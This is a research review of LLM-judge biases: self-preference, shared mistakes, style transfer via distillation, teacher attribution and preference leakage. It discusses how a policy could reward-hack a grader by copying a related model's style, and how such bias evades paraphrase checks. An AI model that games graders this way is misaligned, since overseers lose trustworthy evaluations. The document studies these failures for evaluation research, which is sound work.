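*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalog of problems with LLM judges, says the judges effectively equate quality with the likelihood of each token. Wataoka and colleagues provide the main evidence for this. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two, then compared the judges' votes with people's votes. Several open models favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, whether the judge had written the answer had little effect on the votes of four of the six models. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias.

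Later results weaken the familiarity explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences between answers in different languages with the answers' perplexities and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared answers with similar perplexity and still found self-preference on programming tasks. Among the most predictable answers, nine open judges wrongly passed their own failed answers 1.48 times as often as those of other models. On medical conversations the ratio was 1.03, so familiarity may explain more there.

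Perplexity is also a poor measure of a family's style because it involves no comparison with other models, unlike the measure Fein and colleagues used. A judge that prefers low-perplexity answers may only be favoring ordinary prose, and a policy could score well with it without sounding like any particular family.

### Shared mistakes

A judge can favor a similar model because both make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity by how often two models make the same mistakes. It builds on error consistency, which measures how often two models are both right or both wrong, beyond what chance would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If two models with that accuracy match on 91%,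 their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper refines this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

In one study, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. For all nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

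This preference for related answers reflects neither quality nor style. Goel and colleagues calculated similarity from the options the models chose, not from their wording. But similar models may also write alike, and the design doesn't separate the effect of similar choices from that of similar writing.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate the effects of style and quality by changing the wording of answers. Judges compared answers to reading-comprehension questions, and each answer included a chosen option and an explanation. Replacing two words of a judge's own explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to favor its own wrong answer. Human raters found the original and edited versions equal in quality, and the edits affected judges more when the text was their own. Restyling code without changing what it did had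 a similar effect.

This is good evidence that wording affects verdicts. But Mahbub and Feng also had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges then favored their own wrong answers more often, even though the paraphrase should have helped the competitor if the judges were rewarding style. Mahbub and Feng think that once the styles matched, the judges chose the answer they agreed with.

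In a further test, however, three stronger judges were more willing to accept a competitor's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written themselves. That explanation may have differed in its arguments as well as its wording, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of style. Together, the results suggest that a policy could gain something from sounding like the judge, but that agreeing with the judge may matter more.

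### Results with newer models

Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on separate yes-or-no criteria instead of overall scores. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed tests as those of unrelated models. Part of that gap exists because stronger models make subtler mistakes. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio fell to about 5. A judge that overlooks a bug while writing code could easily overlook it again while grading, so this looks more like a shared mistake than a preference for style.

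Only some judges favored their own answers. On medical conversations, where the majority vote of five judges was treated as correct, GPT-5 favored its own answers by almost 5 points out of 100, while the two Llama 4 models judged their own answers more harshly than others'. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on many others. That would fit a preference for style, but such criteria are also harder to judge objectively.

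It's also unclear whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced unjustified self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with their stricter control. In Pombal and colleagues' tests of instruction following, more reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more accurate but raised its self-preference ratio from about 1 to 1.6.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Because the models wrote nothing themselves, their phrasing could not influence the ratings, although a simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection about half the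 time.

GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than others', and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher. But other judges also liked the selections that scored well. Chae and colleagues controlled for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that mostly gave one of two adjacent scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. When they labeled selections "your own selection" or "another language model", those with the first label scored about 0.4 points higher, whether or not the label was true.

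Self-preference disappeared when models chose story elements, as one would expect if wording normally causes it. But choosing story elements also differs from answering questions in other ways, such as having no correct answer for a judge to get wrong. A fairer test would have the same models write up their selections and then check whether the preference returns.

### Hard cases

Even a well-controlled experiment requires deciding what counts as quality. Installation instructions can contain the same facts as a paragraph or as a numbered list, but someone typing commands can keep their place more easily in the list. A judge that scores the list higher may be right, and one can check by having people follow both versions and counting their mistakes. If the judge also scores a one-sentence answer higher when it has a bullet point in front, it is rewarding style, because the bullet point doesn't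 help the reader.

Tone is harder, because confidence tells the reader how far to trust an answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a judge gives these invented scores out of 10:

| | "I think it's ..., but check" | "It's ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Sydney (wrong) | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The judge adds 0.8 points for confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. This looks reasonable in the first row, since a correct answer is more useful without needless doubt. In the second row, the answer is wrong and a hedge gives the reader a reason to check it, so the hedged version should score higher. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong would miss this problem, because it would mark both versions of "Sydney" wrong. GPT-4's remark that it couldn't see the user's surroundings is a milder case. The remark was true, and might have helped if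 the user had meant objects in the room.

To show that a judge prefers a style in itself, researchers would need an independent writer or model to rewrite the same answers in several model families' styles. The judge would have to score one family's style higher for both correct and incorrect answers, even when blind readers found the versions equally accurate and useful. Rewrites in the other styles would show whether editing alone raised the scores. Style alone doesn't explain the preference if it appears only when the judge agrees with the answer, or disappears when readers find the versions equally useful. Mahbub and Feng's synonym test comes closest to this design, but it moved text away from the judge's own style, while an imitating policy would have to gain by moving toward it.

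## What a student model copies from its teacher

Distillation can give a student model the style a grader favors before the grader scores any of its outputs. How much of the resulting reward is deserved depends on whether the student also learns its teacher's skill.

### Why style transfers easily

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a student on 10,000 answers from one teacher. The teacher restates the question at the start of 8,000 of them and mentions the boiling point of ethanol in one. Each of the 8,000 answers makes the student slightly more likely to open with a restatement. Only one of the 10,000 answers makes it more likely to give the right boiling point, and later updates can partly undo that effect.

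Style is also easier for the student to learn than facts because it applies to every prompt. Learning to restate the question helps the student predict thousands of other training answers, while learning ethanol's boiling point helps only with questions about ethanol. The student has usually seen numbered lists and polite openings many times in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to make them more likely, whereas it may have to teach an unfamiliar fact from scratch.

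Some real teacher models repeat the same wording across many responses. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compared 19 models' responses to the same 200 math problems. One Qwen3 model opened 126 responses with the same sentence, and Llama-3-70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140.

The transfer is fast as well. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model on answers from one of three teachers. After every 16 examples, they measured how much more probable each candidate teacher's answers had become:

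gain = student's average log-probability per token − starting model's average log-probability per token

After 32 examples, the true teacher's answers had the largest gain, whichever of the three teachers it was. The student had received only two updates by then, and the first had a learning rate close to zero, so in effect one update was enough to identify the teacher.

Students also copy patterns that have no value to a reader. OpenAI's o1 often uses unusual Unicode characters, and Rawat and colleagues found traces of this habit in the probabilities of four students trained on its answers. A teacher's owner can also plant a pattern. In the watermarking schemes that Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026) study in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, a secret key marks some tokens as "green" at each step, and the teacher chooses those tokens more often than it otherwise would. A student trained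 on the text picks up a weaker form of the same bias, although the green tokens have nothing in common except that the key marked them.

### The 2023 imitation study

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT conversations and answers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

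The models had become much more like ChatGPT in style. The last column of this table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit:

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
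| Word overlap | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

More than half of each change came with the first 20 million tokens.

The models' factual knowledge did not improve with their style. After training on the conversations, the 7B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on tests of general knowledge and programming didn't improve either. When Gudibande and colleagues asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, their best imitation model gave a completely wrong explanation, organized like ChatGPT's into an overview, a list of differences and a summary.

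As the amount of imitation data grew, accuracy on Natural Questions fell, but ratings from crowdworkers and GPT-4 stayed roughly level. This is early evidence for premise 4, that ordinary evaluation can miss the problem.

However, the high ratings partly reflected a real improvement, because the imitation models followed instructions much better than the models they started from. The drop in factual scores may also overstate how much knowledge the models lost. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a short answer, so a model that has learned to reply conversationally could lose points without forgetting any facts. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks.

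### When the student gains ability

Even in 2023, imitation could transfer content. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers, modeled on Natural Questions, and trained LLaMA on them. The 13B model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Some of the gain may have come from learning to give short answers, but these examples also focused on the kind of knowledge being tested, unlike the public conversations.

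Later distillation often used reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its final answer. The facts in a trace change between problems, but steps such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result recur, as stock opening phrases do. A student can therefore learn a method from the same kind of repetition that teaches it a style.

Jang and colleagues, following a design by Rawat and colleagues, trained 24 small students on 1,000 math answers each. They used four starting models and three teachers. Two of the teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-8B, write reasoning traces, and the third, Llama-3.3-70B, does not. After training, 19 of the 24 students were better at math than their starting models.

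That result is weaker evidence of new ability than it seems. Three of the four starting models had no instruction tuning, so they may have improved partly by learning to answer in the expected form. The fourth, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, improved when Llama-3.3-70B taught it but not when either of the reasoning models taught it.

A follow-up experiment is more convincing, because its students had already learned to answer math problems from one teacher. Jang and colleagues then trained them on 800 answers from a different teacher, counting a teacher as stronger if its own students had scored higher. Median accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on both grade-school and competition problems after a switch to a stronger teacher, and fell by about 11 and 14 points, respectively, after a switch to a weaker one. The experiment didn't include students trained only on the second teacher, so it can't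 show how much ability remained from the first.

The students probably adopted the weaker teacher's way of working through a problem, rather than forgetting that much math from 800 of its answers. If so, their style and ability changed together. One problem says that a third of "them" have wilted flowers, where "them" could mean vases or flowers. Qwen3-8B writes "let me check" and then works through both readings. A student that copies the phrase may also learn to do the checking.

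The 2023 result comes from fairly weak models trained on broad chat data, so it doesn't show that distillation transfers only style. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model helped much more than adding imitation data.

### Identifying the teacher from the student

If a student keeps enough of its teacher's style, researchers should be able to identify the teacher from the student's text. Comparing the words directly doesn't work well. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on text from five open models, for tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. Similarity between a student's text and a candidate teacher's barely helped identify the true teacher, scoring about 0.52 where 0.5 is chance. This makes sense for summaries, because their words depend mostly on the article, not on the model.

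Perplexity was also unreliable. Movie-review summaries by Gemma's own student were much less predictable to Gemma than summaries by other students. A judge that simply favored predictable text would therefore not always favor its own student.

Grammatical patterns identified a student's teacher better than plain text similarity did. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "let me check" and "let us begin" both become verb, pronoun, verb. They trained a classifier on the teachers' most common four-word patterns and applied it to the students' text. Its accuracy was between 51% and 71% on seven datasets, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier that used sequences of actual words scored between 44% and 68%, and was slightly better on one dataset. Word choice therefore also carries some information about the teacher, even though plain similarity doesn't detect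 it.

Jang and colleagues also use parts of speech, but they correct for the fact that some models write like everyone else. They average each candidate teacher's patterns into a profile and measure how far the student's responses are from it. Then they subtract the average distance between the other candidates' responses and that profile, and divide by the spread of those distances.

Suppose a student is slightly closer to candidate teacher A, at a distance of 0.40, than to candidate B, at 0.44. The other candidates are on average 0.38 from A and 0.54 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. The student's corrected scores are (0.40 − 0.38) / 0.05 = 0.4 for A and (0.44 − 0.54) / 0.05 = −2 for B. The method picks B as the teacher because its score is lower.

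Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, take another approach. They adapt one language model separately to text from each family, then check which version makes the student's text most probable. The table shows how often each method chose correctly when the true teacher, or its family, was among the candidates:

| Study | Students | Candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | GPT-2 students, seven datasets | 5 | 51–71% |
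| Rawat and colleagues | 19 small math students | 4 | 19 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues | 7 public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 7 of 7 |
| Jang and colleagues | 19 small math students | 4 | 19 of 19 |
| Jang and colleagues | 12 public models derived from students of DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Ko and colleagues | 6 public students of GPT, Claude or Gemini | 3 families | 6 of 6 |

Choosing the teacher from a list that includes it is easier than deciding whether it is on the list. When Jang and colleagues let their method answer "none" and required the same result on two sets of prompts, it identified the teacher for 18 of the 19 math students and for 15 of 19 other students trained on ordinary conversation. It never accepted a wrong candidate after they removed the true teacher. In a similar test, Rawat and colleagues' method detected the teacher for 13 of 19 math students. It succeeded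 for every student of the two reasoning teachers but for only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B.

### What remains after further training

DeepSeek trained two small Qwen models on text from R1, its reasoning model. Other groups trained those two further, producing 12 models that are especially relevant to reward hacking. Ten of the 12 went through reinforcement learning or self-play without new text from R1. Jang and colleagues could still identify R1 as the original teacher of all 12, on both math and conversation prompts.

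A policy can therefore still have its teacher's style after reinforcement learning. The 12 models did not consistently lean more toward R1 than the students they came from. Seven did on one set of math prompts, but only three did on another.

Training on a second teacher's text quickly replaces the style a student learned from its first. In 36 runs, Jang and colleagues trained students on 800 answers from a new teacher. Their method for identifying a student's teacher picked the new one in 16 runs after 40 answers and in all 36 after 200. In a separate set of 18 runs, they removed the second teacher from the candidates at the end of training to test whether the method would identify the first. It did so in six runs, the number expected from guessing.

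### Where identification fails

A student's teacher is harder to identify when the candidates include the teacher's other students. Jang and colleagues tested seven students of R1 against ten candidate teachers, and their method identified R1 every time. When they added six other students of R1 to the candidates, it identified R1 for only one of the seven. The method from Rawat and colleagues still identified R1 for six, but it requires a copy of the student from before distillation, which outsiders may not have. Without that copy, the text may show which group of models a student resembles but not which of them taught it.

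The teacher's instructions can also disguise its style. Rawat and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer in a specialized math format and trained four students on the results. Their usual method identified the teacher for only two of the students. The method identified it for three when they showed the candidate teachers some of the student's answers before collecting the candidates' text.

When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning traces and used only its final answers, their method didn't identify R1 as the teacher of any student. This is the most important failure for graders, because a grader that reads only the final answer may see much less of the teacher's style than these high success rates suggest.

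Jang and colleagues' main results have a similar limitation, because they come from the first 2,000 characters of each response, which may contain only reasoning. All 19 math students still leaned toward their teacher in the last 500 characters, but the average lean was about a third as large as in the first 500. Those last characters weren't always from a final answer, since the setup cut off very long responses. It is still unclear how much of a reasoning teacher's style reaches the answer.

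### How common distillation is

Developers of open models often document their teachers. Jang and colleagues list GPT-4o as a source of training text for the Allen Institute's Olmo 2, and DeepSeek-R1 for Olmo 3. Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right, learned from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After that training, its text became more like both teachers' text.

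Companies that sell access to their models now prohibit customers from using the outputs to train competing models. As Jang and colleagues note, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in February 2026 that others had tried to collect outputs for that purpose.

When developers don't disclose a teacher, outsiders can only look for a resemblance. Ko and colleagues compared recent models with GPT, Claude and Gemini. Their method matched 94% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts and 85% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude, and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. For students with known teachers, it matched between 63% and 94% of texts to the right family.

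These matches don't prove distillation. The method compared texts with only three families, and a model could also pick up a family's style from AI-written text on the web or from another model's student. But the method doesn't always find a match. It rejected all three families for 68% of the texts from Falcon3-7B-Instruct and 75% of those from Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct, neither of which has a reported teacher in those families. For MiniMax, Kimi and DeepSeek, the rejection rate was at most 0.4%.

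## Judges that favor students of a related teacher

A student that writes like its teacher may get higher scores than it deserves from a judge related to that teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They compared students with the same base model that differed only in which teacher's answers they had learned from. If two judges disagree about which student is better, the disagreement must come from something the students picked up in training. This differs from self-preference because the judge wrote none of the answers it scores.

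### How the score works

Preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the teacher scores the student's answers higher than an equally capable but unrelated judge would. Li and colleagues consider three kinds of relatedness:

- The teacher and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

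Their score requires two students, one trained on answers from teacher A and the other on answers from teacher B. Both teachers then act as judges and compare the students' answers to the same questions:

leakage score = ½ × [(own_A − avg_A) / avg_A + (own_B − avg_B) / avg_B]

Here own_A is the win rate that judge A gives to A's student, and avg_A is that student's average win rate under the two judges. The terms for B work the same way. These win rates are invented:

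| | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's student wins | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| B's student wins | 40% | 56% | 48% |

A's student has a win rate 8 points higher with its own teacher as judge than on average, a relative gain of 15.4% (8/52). B's student also gains 8 points, or 16.7% (8/48). The leakage score is the mean of these percentages, 16.0%. If there are no ties and the students are about evenly matched, the score is close to the number of points a student's win rate changes when the judge is switched, which is 16 here.

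Because both judges see the same answers, a student can't raise the score just by giving better ones. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is important. Judges from four model families compared answers from the same four families. The gap between each judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflected how good each family's answers were (the correlation was 0.95), so Qwen appeared strongly biased and Yi hardly at all. When the researchers held the answers fixed and compared judges instead, Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge than from the others.

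A high leakage score still doesn't show which judge is wrong. In the invented example, judge A could be biased by 16 points while judge B is accurate, or each could be biased by 8. The judges could also have different but reasonable standards. If A gives higher scores to detailed answers and B to brief ones, each will have taught its student to write the kind of answer it scores highly.

### Results by pair of teachers

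Li and colleagues sampled 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B answer them. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, which gave three students per base model. They chose the pretrained versions of both because instruction tuning might already have included text from other models. The judges compared the students on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard, with 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805. A later experiment added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the leakage scores, averaged over the two benchmarks:

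| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The largest scores are big enough to change which student wins. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as judge, but only 36.8% of the time with Gemini as judge.

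GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 gave almost the same win rates, and a significance test on the Arena-Hard results found no leakage for that pair with either base model. This could mean that neither judge favors its own student, or that both have the same bias. If both overrated GPT-4o's style by 10 points, the leakage score would be zero, even though GPT-4o's student would be getting undeserved wins from both. A shared bias is realistic, since the five reward models Fein and colleagues tested all favored text typical of the same Qwen model.

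Li and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the majority vote of three human annotators on the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to those votes, Gemini favored its own students most, GPT-4o less and Llama-3.3 least. So the high scores for pairs with Gemini may be mostly due to Gemini's bias as a judge, though 100 questions is a small sample.

Leakage also appeared with Chinese training data and questions, averaging 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English for the same base model. Smaller students tended to have higher leakage scores. Among Llama-3 students, the score was 26.8% at 1 billion parameters and 23.4% at 8 billion. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as format. When the researchers replaced part of the teacher's text with answers from humans or various other models, leakage fell roughly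 in proportion to the amount replaced, and they found no safe threshold.

Small differences between these scores don't mean much. Repeating the experiment three times changed them by only about a point, but rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 18.4% to 16.5%.

### When the judge is only a relative

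Li and colleagues tested other kinds of relatedness with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

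For the inheritance rows, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini generated the training answers for a new Mistral model. The original teacher, acting as judge, favored this second-generation student almost as much as the first student. A developer could therefore cause leakage by training on an open model's outputs without knowing which model taught the open model.

A judge can also inherit a bias toward its teacher. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that small judges trained on GPT-4's evaluations ranked GPT-4's answers too high. The judges rewarded vividness and depth of knowledge, which are typical of GPT-4, and overlooked serious flaws such as being off topic.

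The drop within families is harder to interpret because the two rows used different judges. The same-series row used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the last row used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older models and weaker judges. Inconsistent judging lowers the score even when the judges' preferences stay the same. If both judges in the invented example chose at random in half of their comparisons, the win rates of 60% and 44% would become 55% and 47%, and the leakage score would fall from 16% to 8%.

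Another result suggests a judge from a different generation can still be biased. When Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 as a judge in a later experiment. The GPT and Gemini pair scored 17.5%, close to its earlier AlpacaEval scores.

Awuni and colleagues provide separate evidence that judges favor answers from their own model family. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Controlling for human preferences on a subset of the pairs didn't weaken the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token to that judge as other text, and controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. This reduction fits a preference for familiar style, but similar content would also be more predictable. The study tested models from the judge's family rather than students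 trained on its text, so it doesn't replicate leakage.

### Copying answers and learning from choices

Besides training students to copy their teacher's text, Li and colleagues used DPO to train students on the teacher's choices. They first fine-tuned the base model on human-written data. Each teacher then picked the better of two answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the model on those choices. In a third method, they put four of the teacher's answers in the model's prompt as examples, without training it on the teacher's output.

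| How the student learned from the teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on its answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on its choices | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of its answers in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Reward hacking requires the policy to learn the style from the grader's preferences, and DPO is the only method in the table that tests this. It produced less than a quarter as much leakage as copying. Its score of 5.2% comes from one pair of teachers and one base model, and it is smaller than the 10-point change from rewording the instructions. The score is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, that training against a grader moves a policy toward the style the grader favors.

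One reason for the low score is that a choice between two answers contains much less information than an answer. Fine-tuning on a 400-token answer gives the student 400 examples of how its teacher continues a text. A DPO pair only shows which of two answers the teacher preferred, and it can't teach a stylistic feature that both answers share. If the teacher prefers numbered lists but only 5% of the pairs have a list in just one answer, the student can't learn that preference from the other 95%. Reinforcement learning can produce many more comparisons, and it takes them from the policy's current answers, so the DPO result isn't an upper limit on what a grader could teach.

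Scores can carry information that people wouldn't notice. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small student models to write lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that they had made to favor one animal, and the reward was the probability it assigned to each list. In 17 of the 46 valid versions of the experiment, the student's own preference moved toward the judge's animal, although the student never saw any text from the judge. The shifts were small. A shift of about the reported size would change the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%.

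However, Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. The judge's bias still affected its scores, but the lists it favored didn't move the student toward the animal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), which studied a similar effect in pairwise choices, also used the same model as student and judge, because earlier work had found stronger transfer between models with the same architecture. These results may not carry over to a policy that imitates another family's style, since the policy and judge would usually come from different families and style is visible in the text, unlike these hidden traits.

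### What the judges respond to

Judges apparently don't need to recognize their students to favor them. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a given answer came from a model trained on its outputs, and accuracy ranged from 41% to 53%. When asked which of two answers its student had written, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time and Gemini 44%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3.3 was right only 29.8% of the time, which is too far below chance to be guessing. It may have distinguished between the students' answers but attributed them to the wrong students.

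The students' answers were nonetheless easy to tell apart. After training on examples, BERT, a small and much older language model, was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of three students had written an answer, compared with 33% for guessing. The classifier could have used differences in length or content as well as style, so its success doesn't prove that style causes the leakage.

Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming. This could be because style decides close cases, and a judge is less likely to choose on style when one answer is clearly wrong. It could also be because the judges disagree more about what makes good writing.

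To test style more directly, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers while keeping the meaning. One version neutralized tone and sentence rhythm, which they call style in a narrow sense. The others changed format or wording:

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Tone and rhythm neutralized | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
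| Format neutralized | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

For the GPT and Gemini pair, neutralizing either tone or format removed nearly half of the leakage. For the Llama and Gemini pair, neutralizing either one removed less than a quarter, and changing the wording had almost no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT judges respond more to style and Llama judges more to format, but the difference between 14.6% and 14.5% is too small to support that.

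This is the best evidence that style causes part of the leakage. Rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop, because one kind of rewriting left the Llama and Gemini score nearly unchanged. But a rewrite that flattens the tone may also remove an example or a useful qualification, and Li and colleagues don't report a separate check of the rewritten answers' quality. They also didn't remove all three features at once, so it's unclear whether the remaining leakage comes from leftover style or from content. A student may learn from its teacher which points to include and which opinions to express, and rephrasing wouldn't remove those.

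### Why paraphrasing failed as a remedy

The rewriting experiment suggests an obvious remedy, which is to paraphrase answers before judging them. It failed when Li and colleagues tested it against human preferences. They collected pairs of answers that people had already compared and that included one by Vicuna, Alpaca or another student of GPT models, with GPT-4 as the judge. They then measured error bias:

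error bias = P(judge picks the target | people preferred the other answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred the target)

Suppose people preferred the target answer in 200 pairs and the other answer in another 200. If the judge wrongly picks the target 60 times and wrongly picks the other answer 24 times, its error rates are 30% and 12%, and the error bias is 18 points. A judge that makes many mistakes still has an error bias of zero if the two error rates are equal.

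| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge about the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all cases | 20.7 |
| Correction based on similar cases | 7.3 |

Li and colleagues don't explain why paraphrasing failed, but the difference between the measures probably matters. The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same answers, so a bias that both judges share cancels out. Error bias includes every kind of mistake that favors the target. If GPT-4 favors an answer because it is longer, or because it makes a false claim that GPT-4 would also make, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning won't help.

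Removing stylistic differences can make other biases matter more, as it did when Mahbub and Feng had judges paraphrase their competitors' answers. The judges also recognized their own answers more often in that experiment, so they could still identify them by their content. In Li and colleagues' test, people had rated the original answers, not the paraphrases. If paraphrasing made a good answer less clear, the judge could be right to reject it, and the test would still count that as a mistake.

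This test may not have measured leakage. The main text describes pairs in which one answer comes from a student, but according to the appendix, the other answer in each pair comes from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the test may have measured GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its students' answers.

The successful method, contextual calibration, estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of similar cases and adjusts the verdict accordingly, leaving the answers unchanged. If the judge favors the target by 30 points on writing questions and by none on math, the method can correct the writing verdicts and leave the math verdicts alone. A single correction of 15 points would be too small for writing and would bias the math verdicts, which may be why the uniform correction didn't help. Contextual calibration doesn't require knowing what causes the bias, but the separate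 cases have to resemble the new ones.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends this idea. A judge is calibrated if people agree with it 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A judge that favors its own family is overconfident about that family's answers, even if it is calibrated on average. The paper's method corrects confidence within many overlapping groups at once, including some that nobody specified in advance. In tests on human preference data, it reduced calibration errors and made the judge's predictions more accurate.

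### Leaderboards and later tests

The evidence that leakage affects public leaderboards is weak. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a preview version of GPT-4 was the judge, with rankings on LMArena, where people vote. Among the 41 models on both leaderboards, three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, or four places in total, and the GPT-4 preview itself ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues don't compare these shifts with those of unrelated models.

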